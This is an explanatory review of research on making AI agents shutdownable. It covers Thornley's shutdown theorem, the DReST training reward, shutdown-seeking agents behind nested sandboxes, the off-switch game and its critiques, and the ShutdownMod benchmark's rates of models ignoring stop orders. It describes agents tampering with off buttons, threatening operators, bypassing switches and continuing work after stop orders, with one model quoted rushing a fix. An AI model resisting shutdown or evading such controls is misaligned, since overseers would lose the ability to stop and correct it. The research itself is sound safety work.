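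Thornley doubts that training an agent to dislike tampering can give any real assurance, though the condition about tampering is the obvious one to break. An agent can keep people from pressing a button in many ways, including misleading arguments, threats and decoy buttons, and if it is punished for some of them, it may learn to avoid only those. Its dislike may also be too weak, in which case an agent that behaved well in training could still tamper later if it had enough to gain.

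### Why useful agents tend to have a preference

The theorem would pose no problem if agents had no preference between continuing to run and stopping. Thornley shows that this is hard to achieve if the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two outcomes it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

He imagines an agent whose job is to discover facts. It can discover from 0 to 5 facts in either a short run or a long run, and it prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent is indifferent between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 3, it must prefer a long run with 4 to that short run, because it prefers a long run with 4 to a long run with 3. The agent can therefore be indifferent between each short run and at most one long run, which makes at most 6 of the 36 pairs. In the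 other 30 or more, it has a preference that could lead it to tamper with the button.

Tampering with the button takes time and energy, but another of Thornley's theorems shows that this deters patient agents less. A useful fact-finder should be willing to give up 50 facts now for 101 facts at the next step. If it assigns zero value to discovering nothing before a shutdown, it will also give up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown at the next step and discover 101 facts instead. More patient agents will give up more to prevent shutdown. Impatient agents are safer but less useful, because little worthwhile work produces results immediately.

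### What changes when someone asks the agent to stop

Thorstad leaves five of the six conditions unchallenged. He objects that the theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to do anything. When his dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, it would rather eat it than not, but when told to drop it, the dog prefers to obey and does so. An agent might likewise prefer to keep running in general but to stop when asked.

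According to Thorstad, a shutdown request can change both what the agent believes and what it prefers. The request is evidence that continuing to run may be dangerous, especially if the person can say how worried they are. Suppose an agent scores 10 for a normal run, −1,000 for a catastrophe and 0 for stopping. If it puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent, continuing is worth about 9. If an urgent request raises its estimate to 3 per cent, continuing is worth 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 1,000 = −20.3, so it prefers to stop. Some designs leave the agent uncertain about what its owner wants so that it will update in this way.

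The request to stop also becomes part of the agent's history. An agent that cares about respecting people's wishes will not value a history in which it then blocked the button the same as one in which it complied. This breaks the condition that the agent not mind having tampered, even if nobody specifically trained it to dislike tampering.

To answer this, Thorstad says, supporters of the argument would have to defend the assumption that agents will be badly confused about morality and human preferences, or largely unconcerned with them, even when people state those preferences emphatically. Thornley has argued only that it is hard to build agents that *always* do what people want. This is a much weaker claim, because an agent can often disobey people, as Thorstad's dog does, without being willing to kill them.

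In the numerical example, an agent that counts only its own chess games scores a catastrophe as 0 instead of −1,000. After the urgent request, continuing to run is still worth 0.97 × 10 = 9.7, so the warning has almost no effect. Thorstad is right that the theorem does not show that future agents will be like this. However, a switch that works only because the agent cares about human wishes may fail if the agent's goals turn out badly.

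### Preferences only between histories of the same length

Thornley's own remedy is to give up completeness. An agent with incomplete preferences can have a gap between two outcomes, meaning that it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. Slightly improving one outcome distinguishes a gap from indifference. If an agent is indifferent between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 3 facts, adding a fact to the long run makes it prefer the long run. If it has a gap between them, it may still prefer neither.

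He proposes Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions up to shutdown. Under POST, the fact-finder prefers 5 facts to 4 when both runs are short or both are long, but has no preference in any of the 36 pairs of a short run with a long one. It can still be competent, because it prefers to discover more facts in a run of any given length.

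In practice, an agent usually has to choose without knowing how long the run will last, and POST alone does not determine what it does then. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley proves that POST, together with other conditions, implies Neutrality+, a rule under which the agent maximises expected utility but ignores the probabilities of the different trajectory lengths. The following invented figures show the effect.

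| | Facts in a short run | Facts in a long run | Chance of a long run | Ordinary expected number of facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 4 | 10 | 50% | 7 |
| Prevent a press | 3 | 9 | 90% | 8.4 |

An ordinary maximiser prevents the press because doing so makes a long run more likely. A neutral agent ignores that change in probability. Preventing the press would leave it with one fewer fact whether the run is short or long, so it leaves the button alone. If the two run lengths are weighted equally, leaving the button alone scores 7 and preventing the press scores 6. Any other fixed weights would give the same ranking.

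This rule protects the button only if tampering hinders the agent's task. Suppose the button's cable is in the way and cutting it saves the agent enough time to discover half a fact more in either kind of run. A neutral agent then has a reason to cut it, just as the agent with utility indifference did. Neutrality also gives it no reason to repair a broken button.

### Rewarding an agent for varying its run length

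Developers cannot write POST directly into a neural network, so Thornley and others designed a reward meant to produce it in training, called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). It gives an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing the same trajectory length. To do well, the agent has to choose at random between lengths and pursue its goal effectively within each one. According to *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2025), the first paper to test DReST, an agent that follows the best policy for this reward satisfies POST. The claim relies on defining preference by behaviour, so that choosing at random counts as having no preference.

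A simple version of the reward shows why choosing at random earns more than always choosing the same length. Suppose an agent does four runs, each short or long, and always collects everything possible for the length it chose. A run earns 1 point, multiplied by 0.9 for every earlier run of the same length. If the agent always chooses long runs, it earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 3.44 points. If it remembered its earlier runs, it could alternate and earn 1 + 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 3.8. Without that memory, it can toss a fair coin before each run and earn about 3.71 points on average.

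Thornley and four co-authors tried DReST on simple agents in small grids containing coins and a "shutdown-delay button". An agent that steps on this button gets more time before the grid shuts down. The agents learned to score well on two measures. Neutrality is the entropy of the run length, a standard measure of unpredictability in bits:

Neutrality = −Σ Pr(L = l) × log₂ Pr(L = l)

Here L is the length of the run, and the sum covers every possible length *l*. With two lengths, an even split gives 1 bit, a split of 90 to 10 gives about 0.47 bits, and always choosing the same length gives 0 bits.

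Usefulness compares the coins an agent collects with the most that any policy could expect to collect in a run of the same length. It averages these shares according to how often the agent chooses each length:

Usefulness = Σ Pr(L = l) × (expected coins at length l ÷ best possible expected coins at length l)

Consider an agent that chooses short runs half the time and long runs half the time. If it collects 1 of a possible 1 coin in short runs and 3 of a possible 4 in long runs, its Usefulness is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875.

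Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the experiments to neural networks. They trained grid agents with PPO and A2C, two standard algorithms for deep reinforcement learning, and fine-tuned two language models with about 8 billion parameters each. They then tested all four on tasks that had not appeared in training. The authors' summary of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* gives these scores:

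| Agent | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Grid agent trained with PPO | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Grid agent trained with A2C | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An agent that chose one of two lengths about 79 per cent of the time would score 0.75 on Neutrality. The grid agents also scored higher on Usefulness than agents trained with a more conventional reward, by 11 per cent with PPO and 18 per cent with A2C.

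DReST changes the reward, not the learning algorithm, so developers can combine it with their existing training methods for language models. The results show that the trained behaviour carries over to similar new tasks, but they are weaker evidence that agents will stop on command. In a grid with two lengths, a perfectly Neutral agent still delays its shutdown half the time. The case for safety also requires that an agent with no preference between lengths will not give anything up to change them, even in situations very different from its training.

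The language models are also small by current standards. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven larger or newer models on stop requests, and none complied fully in every scenario.

### What neutrality costs

Thorstad argues that DReST produces safe behaviour by making agents worse at their work. He compares a neutral agent to a man who reasons that he shouldn't pay his taxes because he will be better off with the money whether or not he is jailed for nonpayment. The man overlooks that paying makes jail less likely. Similarly, a neutral agent does the best it can for each possible length of time before shutdown but ignores its own influence on that length.

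He illustrates the drawback with a grid containing two coins, where a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An agent trained in the usual way often learns to press the button and collect both coins. An agent trained with DReST randomises between runs of two and five steps. If an agent can reach one coin in two steps and both in five, the conventionally trained agent collects 2 coins per run and the DReST agent averages 1.5. Both have a Usefulness of 1, because each collects as many coins as the length of its run allows.

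Thorstad notes that the loss grows without limit as more coins are added that can be collected only in the longer run. With 100 coins in the longer run, the neutral agent averages 50.5 and loses 49.5. When there are two possible lengths, the neutral agent takes the longer run half the time, so it never loses more than half of what the usual agent collects. With ten equally likely lengths, the loss could approach 90 per cent if nearly all the coins required the longest run.

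Cullen and colleagues accept part of this criticism. According to Thorstad, they note that their Usefulness measure differs from the ordinary idea of usefulness, which the expected number of coins captures better. The agents' gains of 11 and 18 per cent in Usefulness therefore do not mean that they collected more coins by the same percentages.

Neutrality is a bigger drawback for agents whose work often involves extending their own run. An agent that books flights while somebody else decides when to stop it might lose very little. A cleaning robot that has to return to its charger is a harder case, because charging takes time now to make a longer run possible, and neutrality discourages that kind of trade. The designer could count only a stop order as the end of a run and treat a flat battery as an ordinary setback. But the agent would then have to learn this distinction in training and apply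 it correctly to situations that its training did not include.

### Agents whose goal is to be shut down

A more radical design makes shutdown the agent's goal. Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter studied an early version in 2016. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes their model as one in which the agent immediately heads for a "death" state if it can, and cannot leave once there. Such an agent doesn't resist shutdown, but it also performs no other tasks.

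In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson discuss how to get work out of an agent whose goal is to be shut down. People can keep the agent away from its off switch and offer access in return for completed tasks. If it later becomes capable enough to reach the switch by itself, it turns itself off.

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops this into an automatic safety device. The agent should shut itself down at a certain level of ability, as a boiler's valve opens at a certain pressure. Its primary goal is to be shut down, and its secondary goal, if it cannot manage that, is to do its job. The developer puts the agent in two nested sandboxes (closed software environments). The outer one is as strong as possible. The inner one is deliberately weak, and the off switch is just outside it.

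The developer also adds easy exits that match particular dangers. For example, unrestricted web access would be dangerous, so the developer sets up a public website and tells the agent that a single visit will cause a shutdown. An agent that gains access to the web can then achieve its main goal at once, and has no need to do anything else there. For the danger of manipulation, Conitzer suggests puzzles that require an understanding of how people think. Solving these should be easier than manipulating the people who run the system.

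Most tripwires become less reliable when a system learns about them and avoids setting them off, but this one works only if the system knows about it and wants to trigger it.

### When an agent forces others to stop it

Thornley's theorem also applies to an agent that prefers shutdown. If the agent meets the six conditions, it will try to get the shutdown button pressed, and a patient agent will give up something it values to do so. People tend to switch off systems that behave dangerously, so an agent that wants to be off may have a reason to threaten people or do damage.

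Suppose an agent scores 10 points for being shut down and loses 1 point for every hour it waits. It can finish a task in three hours, after which its owner will switch it off, for a score of 7. Or it can spend an hour threatening the owner to get switched off sooner, which works half the time. If the threat fails, the agent still has to do the three-hour task.

- Do the task: 10 − 3 = 7
- Threaten first: 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 6 = 7.5
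- Solve a puzzle that opens the inner sandbox in half an hour: 9.5

Without the puzzle, the agent makes the threat. The puzzle removes this incentive by offering an easier exit, but only if the agent can solve it. An agent that is good at making threats and bad at puzzles would still make threats, so the developer has to predict which abilities will develop together.

An agent whose only goal is to be off may also choose a dangerous way of shutting down. Conitzer mentions blowing up the world, or starting other powerful AI systems to make sure the shutdown succeeds. If the goal is only to press the button, the agent might find a way to press it without shutting down, and then gather resources to press it many more times. Conitzer suggests giving the agent the goal of shutting down by pressing the button, quickly and with little effect on the world, though this is hard to specify exactly.

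He sets out a short proof that the valve would prevent dangerous AI, mainly to show how much the proof has to assume. For every dangerous set of abilities, a lesser set must be enough to escape the inner sandbox. Developers must test a system between those two levels before they build a dangerous one. That system must escape and press the button immediately, and the developers must then stop building stronger systems. If abilities jump from below the escape level to above the dangerous level, no system triggers the valve before a dangerous one is built.

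Conitzer considers these assumptions strong. A system trained to complete every task it receives might postpone its shutdown until it had finished its secondary job, and make large changes to the world on the way. Even if the valve works, the system's operators could restart it behind a stronger inner sandbox because they want the work done. Each such restart raises the ability needed to open the valve, which may eventually exceed the level at which the system becomes dangerous.

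The valve could also open at a bad moment. If a system worked well for years, people might come to depend on it for essential services before it found a way out and switched itself off. They could go back to an earlier version, but if the system had escaped by using a widely published discovery, the earlier version might be able to do the same. Conitzer therefore prefers exits that a system either finds at once or never finds.

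## Agents that accept the off switch because they are uncertain

Developers have to keep a shutdown-seeking agent away from its own switch. Another design gives the agent a reason to leave the switch working and under someone else's control. The agent tries to do what a person wants but doesn't know exactly what that is, so an order to stop is useful evidence that it was about to make a mistake.

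### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced this idea to a game between a robot and a person. The robot has one action available, such as selling some of her shares. The action has a value U to her, positive if it would leave her better off and negative if it would leave her worse off. She knows U but cannot write it down for the robot, which has only a probability for each possible value. The robot's aim is to make her score as high as possible. It moves first and has three options:

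- It can act at once, for instance by disabling the switch first. The score is then U.
- It can switch itself off, for a score of 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. She then either lets it go ahead, for a score of U, or switches the robot off, for a score of 0.

If the person judges correctly, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting therefore always yields the larger of U and 0. Before the robot knows U, its options have these expected values:

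- Act: E[U]
- Stop: 0
- Wait: E[max(U, 0)]

Whatever the value of U, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0. Its average is therefore at least as large as the average of either, so waiting is never the worse choice. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

- Act: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
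- Stop: 0
- Wait: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

A working switch is worth 4 points to this robot. An agent with utility indifference has no reason to mend a frayed cable, but this one would give up anything less than 4 points to mend it. It also has no reason to switch itself off, since waiting scores higher. The design doesn't depend on secrecy, because a robot that knew the whole derivation would still wait.

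Economists and statisticians call this effect the value of information. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability and then chooses the action with the highest expected utility. In the off-switch game, the robot learns from the person's decision whether U is positive or negative.

This works only if the decision to press the switch depends on U. If a faulty relay cut the robot's power half the time regardless of what it was doing, leaving the relay in place would be worth 0.5 × 2 = 1. Acting at once would be worth 2, so the robot would bypass the relay. Omohundro's chess robot treated its owner like that relay, as a source of interruptions that gave it no information about its goal.

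The robot must also remain uncertain about the reward. If an ordinary agent can never learn more about an uncertain reward, its designers can replace that reward with its average without changing the agent's behavior. Here the average is 2, and a robot that treated 2 as certain would expect no benefit from asking.

### People who make mistakes

Now let the person make the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth:

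0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

This beats the 2 points for acting only while *e* is below 0.4. The threshold is the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. With equal stakes on both sides, the robot defers as long as the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. The more confident it becomes, the more reliable she has to be:

| Chance that the action is good | Act | Wait, if she never errs | Wait, if she errs 5% of the time |
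|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 9 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

A robot that is certain its action is worth +10 to a person gains nothing by waiting for her decision, and it expects to lose value if she might switch it off by mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that when a robot is certain of a person's preferences, waiting is as good as any other option only if the person is perfectly rational.

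Sometimes that is the right behaviour. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows what it should do, and the toddler couldn't tell faulty driving from a boring trip, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

A fixed error rate is a crude model of an adult, who is more likely to slip when little is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore also use a formula for the probability that the person lets an action go ahead:

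π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

The number β measures how erratic she is. With β = 5, she wrongly stops an action worth 1 point about 45 per cent of the time, one worth 10 points about 12 per cent of the time, and one worth 20 points about 2 per cent of the time. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting, compared with the better of acting and stopping, is:

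Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π′, the slope of π, measures how strongly her decision responds to what is at stake, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if its switch were triggered at random. The first term rises with the robot's uncertainty and can outweigh that loss.

A designer could make a robot more willing to wait by making it more uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated how this would affect the usefulness of a robot sold to customers whose wishes it could observe only roughly. The robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty made it less useful, and the loss was steeper when it had eight actions to choose from than when it had one.

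### Any belief and any pattern of error

The normal distribution and the formula for human error are convenient, but real beliefs and real people need not fit them. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, removed both assumptions. They treat a person who makes a mistake as a rational player who, for that one decision, has the opposite goal. Her behaviour is the same either way, and the change lets them apply standard game theory. They show that the robot's choice depends on only five numbers:

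- P, the probability that the action is good
- G, the average gain if it is good
- L, the average loss if it is bad
- r₁, the probability that she allows a good action
- r₂, the probability that she stops a bad one

Acting is worth P × G − (1 − P) × L. Waiting is worth P × r₁ × G − (1 − P) × (1 − r₂) × L. Subtracting one from the other shows that the robot prefers acting to waiting when:

P × (1 − r₁) × G > (1 − P) × r₂ × L

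The left side is the good she would prevent by wrongly stopping the robot, and the right side is the harm she would prevent by rightly stopping it.

This version separates her two kinds of error, approving bad actions and stopping good ones. In the example, a person who approves everything is no use to the robot, because waiting for her is worth 2, the same as acting. If she stops every bad action and half of the good ones, waiting is worth 3, so the robot still asks her. It bypasses her only if she stops more than two thirds of the good ones. An operator can therefore stop many good actions and still keep control, as long as she also stops the bad ones.

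Higher stakes change what the robot does when it doesn't wait for her decision. If the bad outcome loses 100 points instead of 10, acting is worth −34 and waiting is worth 6 − 46e. Once her error rate, e, passes 13 per cent, the robot switches itself off without asking her.

### Deference that fades

The table of confidence levels leads to an objection that critics call the problem of fully updated deference. An uncertain robot has a reason to defer to its owner, but it also has a reason to study the owner until little uncertainty remains, at which point it has little reason to defer.

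The robot may not even wait that long. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that in their game the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and decide for itself. Suppose the person errs 5 per cent of the time, and an archive of her past decisions would mislead the robot only 1 per cent of the time. Waiting for her is then worth 5.5, while disabling the switch and reading the archive is worth 5.9.

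This arguably does little harm if the robot's confidence is justified. When the robot really is right 99 per cent of the time, its owner does better, by her own standards, if it acts than if she intervenes. But an overconfident robot can do worse by not asking. If it puts the chance of success at 99 per cent when it is really 60 per cent, it will act without asking and score 2 on average, whereas asking a person who errs 5 per cent of the time would have scored 5.5.

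Asking must also carry little or no penalty. Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave pointed out in 2022 that the main results of the game depend on this. If answering a question takes time worth 1 point to the person, the robot in the first example still gains 3 points by asking. At 99 per cent confidence, it gains at most 0.1 before subtracting that point, so it would not ask. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) analyses a version with such a penalty. When the person is rational and the robot has no uncertainty, deferring is only as good as the better of acting and stopping, so any penalty for asking makes deferring worse.

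### Errors in the robot's model

The robot's uncertainty helps only if it covers what has gone wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single sign error can defeat the design. The game is based on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a robot tries to maximise a person's reward while inferring that reward from her behaviour.

In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows which value is correct. In 10 per cent of cases, a programming error flips a sign, so the robot reads the −50 as +54. This faulty robot is still uncertain, but only about whether the risky action is worth 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so nothing it could learn from the person would change its choice. It ignores her advice and, if Carey adds a shutdown button, the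 order to stop as well.

The disaster happens in 5 per cent of cases, when the error and the bad value coincide. Even if every other case had the maximum value of 2, the average would be 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6, so the person would do better not to use the robot.

An urgent warning of disaster would make matters worse here, because the faulty robot scores the disaster as +54. Thorstad expects such a warning to make an agent stop.

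Carey compares this robot with one whose programmers have hard-coded it to shut down on command. The person can then recommend the safe action and press the button if the robot chooses the risky one anyway. She gets 1 in the 90 per cent of cases where the robot works properly and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9. The hard-coded stop is only a partial answer, since a faulty robot will take a route around the button if it can.

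A wrong prior (the probabilities the robot starts with) can cause the same failure. The theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues is still valid, but it does not apply here because its conditions are not met. Carey argues that this is a serious gap because people need a shutdown button precisely for cases where every other assurance has failed. He would rather have shutdown depend on one small, verified module than on the robot's entire prior and reward function.

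Milli and colleagues proposed a partial remedy in 2017. The robot follows the person's instructions for a fixed number of steps and then checks how well its model predicts those instructions. Carey replies that a robot protected against only some kinds of modelling error remains vulnerable to the others. His objection is the most damaging for a kill switch, because the design may fail when the robot's model is wrong.

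### Listening without obeying

The robot can also refuse to defer when its model contains no mistake. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) starts from an example by Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of the game. Rob, an AI assistant, can book an expensive hotel for Alice. In one version, Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice always answers correctly, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

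Neth then supposes that her answer is misleading with a small probability ε. The microphone may garble it, or she may be lying, deceiving herself or answering strategically. Deferring is now worth:

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

This falls below 40 when ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent, and Rob then books without asking. If Rob starts out even more confident, a smaller error rate has the same effect.

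Good's theorem still holds here, and Rob would never turn down free information. But information is valuable to an agent that can choose what to do with it, and if Rob defers, he has to carry out Alice's decision. Suppose ε is 2 per cent and Alice refuses. Rob should then think it about 84 per cent likely that she does not want the hotel. He would still book it if he were free to, because he expects the booking to be worth 45 to her if she wants it and −5 if she does not. The value of information therefore gives him a reason to listen to Alice but not always to obey her, and a kill switch works only if he obeys.

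Neth considers the reply that a robot should sometimes overrule a person who may be mistaken. He agrees that this can look reasonable if the robot's prior is reasonable, but it can look very bad if the prior is strange. The game was attractive because designers would not need to specify human values exactly. If deference depends on the prior, they have to get the prior right instead, which is presumably just as hard.

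His other argument is that some agents may not value learning at all. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case, or that works with ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones, may avoid information because it might mislead. Developers could decide not to build such agents, but Neth answers that many people are risk-averse and may want AI systems that are too. Even an ordinary maximiser of expected utility could have trouble. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so any real system would have to approximate it, and an agent that thinks its own updating might go wrong can sometimes rationally refuse free information.

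These arguments show that deference is not guaranteed, but not how often it would fail. In the hotel example, it fails only because the robot is already confident and a mistake would do little harm. In the example with even stakes, the robot would still defer if the person erred up to 40 per cent of the time. Neth replies that misleading signals are common and that one failure could be irreversible. He borrows another of Russell's examples, in which a confident robot carries out a plan to stop climate change without asking, and the plan turns the sky permanently orange.

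### When the robot and the person see different things

*Human Control* proves that four strict conditions restore a guarantee that an agent of this kind never carries on where a vigilant person would have asked it to stop. The agent must be able to work out the model's hidden variable from its observations, it must control whether it shuts down, the person must never ask for a stop that would make things worse, and the agent must know everything else the person observes. The last condition is hard to meet outside a simple model, and so is its reverse, that the person sees everything the agent sees.

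Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, study what happens when each side has some information that the other lacks. In one of their examples, a person wants to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The robot has obtained a program for the job, which works with only one of the two versions, and only the robot knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the program has these values:

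| Her system | Program for 1.0 | Program for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (crashes the computer) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the robot always waits, the person has to judge from her version alone. With version 1.0 the average value is −1, so she stops the robot. With version 2.0 it is 2, so she lets it run. The overall average is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. The pair does better if the robot runs the program for 1.0 without asking and waits only when it has the program for 2.0. The average is then (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. The robot therefore has a reason to bypass the switch even though the person is perfectly rational, both want the same thing, and neither has a false belief.

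In this example, the robot could remove the problem by telling her which program it had. She could then approve exactly the two good combinations, and the average would rise to 2, with the robot always waiting. Garber and colleagues prove that a robot able to pass on everything it observes can always defer without loss. More limited communication does not reliably help. They construct games in which adding one more possible message changes the robot from always waiting to hardly ever waiting.

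Giving the person better information can also make the robot defer to her less often. In a variant with three system versions, the robot always waits for her decision when she can see only whether her version is 1.x or 2.0. When she can see the full version number, the best joint plan has the robot run one type of program without asking. This raises the average score from 1 to about 1.33, but she controls fewer decisions. If she also draws no conclusions from being asked, extra information can even lower the score, so a robot that controls what she sees may have a reason to show her less.

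Garber and colleagues argue that the payoffs in such a game may leave out part of what the person cares about, so the plan with the highest score is not always one she would want. This is their response to a possible defense of the design, that the robot bypasses the switch only when doing so benefits her. They leave open how often situations like these arise in practice.

### What a trained language model would need

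Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Wängberg and colleagues, and Neth all study idealised agents that hold explicit probabilities and choose the option with the highest expected score. None of them tested a language model. Neth notes that the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, has no part that obviously corresponds to such a decision rule.

To have this kind of uncertainty, a language model would need to keep several possibilities open about what its user wants, treat an order to stop as evidence about which one is right, and let that evidence change what it does next. It would also need a fair estimate of how often the user is mistaken. A model can habitually say that it is unsure without meeting these conditions.

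A common training method does little to encourage any of this in a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a scoring function to people's judgements of the model's answers, then train the model to raise its score. Even if the developers are unsure what people meant, the score is still a single number, like the average of 2 in the first example. Shah and colleagues argued in 2020 for training agents in games like this one instead, because an agent that learns what people want while it acts has a reason to ask them.

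A model that stops when told to may not have this uncertainty, since a model trained simply to follow orders would also stop. A better test would vary how reliable the overseer is and how clear the task is, and check whether the model starts to overrule the overseer roughly when the overseer's error rate exceeds the model's. A model that passed would defer to a competent engineer and ignore a toddler. But it would also ignore the engineer whenever it wrongly judged itself more reliable, which is why Carey wanted a stop that does not depend on the model's judgement.

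## Whether current AI models stop when told to

A language model might stop on command because its training rewarded obedience, because the order changes its estimate of what the user wants, or for a reason nobody has identified. Its operator mainly needs to know how often it stops. Biyani and colleagues measured this in October 2026 with ShutdownMod, a method that turns any recording of an AI agent's work into a test of how a model responds to a stop order. Thornley, who helped design DReST, is a co-author.

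### Stop orders inserted into recorded work

A recording contains the agent's instructions, its messages and the results of its actions. A program called the controller cuts the recording, adds a stop order and has the model under test generate the next reply. If the controller cuts a 40-message recording halfway, the model receives the first 20 messages as its own work so far, followed by the order, though a different model may have produced them.

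Under its instructions, the model can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or ask the controller to check the order's digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can make. The check is optional, and after the controller confirms the signature, the model still has to choose whether to stop, postpone or refuse. Postponing, refusing and going on with the task all count as non-compliance. The controller blocks any command that would continue the work, so the test records only what the model tried to do.

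Biyani and colleagues drew 50 tasks each from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that asks for fixes to real software, and Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of tasks done through typed commands. They added 50 recorded sessions of developers working with coding agents, taken from the SWE-chat collection. They tested seven models with six wordings of the order to stop, given at ten points in the recording of each task or session, for a total of 63,000 tests (7 × 150 × 6 × 10). The plainest wording only asked the model to stop. The others cited an emergency halt by a human overseer, a production outage, a scheduled shutdown, a cancelled task, and a limit on tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) that was 95 per cent used up.

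### How often the models carried on

The table gives the percentage of tests in which each model failed to comply.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
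| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| All seven | 0.8 | 3.6 | 1.4 |

At the SWE-chat average, about 14 of every 1,000 stop orders would meet with delay, refusal or continued work. But the averages hide large differences between wordings. On Terminal-Bench 2, Qwen failed to comply with 3.5 per cent of plain requests and 27.5 per cent of orders that cited an outage. On SWE-chat, it failed to comply with 18.2 per cent of plain requests and 5.6 per cent of orders that cited an outage, so a developer who tested only one wording in one setting would have learned very little about how reliably Qwen stops.

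Some of the 18.2 per cent seems to come from confusion about the replies. In nearly half of the non-compliant answers to the plain request on SWE-chat, the model agreed to stop but chose the reply for postponing. Almost all of these answers were Qwen's.

The non-compliance rates also leave out replies that neither stopped nor attempted any work, such as empty or malformed ones. On Terminal-Bench 2, the models gave a valid stop reply in only 90.3 per cent of tests, and DeepSeek did so in 71.5 per cent. If the harness waits for a correctly formed reply before halting, an agent can keep running just because its reply is malformed. A harness that treated every malformed reply as a stop would be safer but would lose some work.

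Open refusal was less common than silent continuation on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2. Postponing and refusing made up 17 and 29 per cent of the non-compliance on these benchmarks, compared with 70.5 per cent on SWE-chat. Most of the other non-compliant replies just issued the next command, so an overseer who watched only for refusals would have missed them.

### What the models gave as their reasons

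A separate AI model sorted the non-compliant replies by the reason they gave, though a stated reason is only weak evidence of what caused the behaviour. On Terminal-Bench 2, the most common reason was that the order looked suspicious (38.6 per cent). Most of these replies came from Qwen, and few came after a signature check. The suspicion had some basis, because on that benchmark the order arrived at the end of the terminal's output, where an outsider's planted instruction might also appear. On SWE-chat, the most common reason was that the task took priority (25.8 per cent). On SWE-bench Verified, more than half of the replies gave no reason, and 14.4 per cent claimed that the work was nearly finished.

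In some replies, the model treated the order to stop as a reason to hurry. When Kimi was told that its token budget was almost gone and that it must stop, it wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

The timing of the stop order also affected non-compliance, but not always in the same direction. On SWE-bench Verified, non-compliance rose from 0.3 per cent in the first tenth of the recordings to 1.2 per cent in the last, where models more often replied that they were almost done. On Terminal-Bench 2, Qwen's rate fell from 21.6 to 2.9 per cent over the same span, largely because it called fewer orders suspicious.

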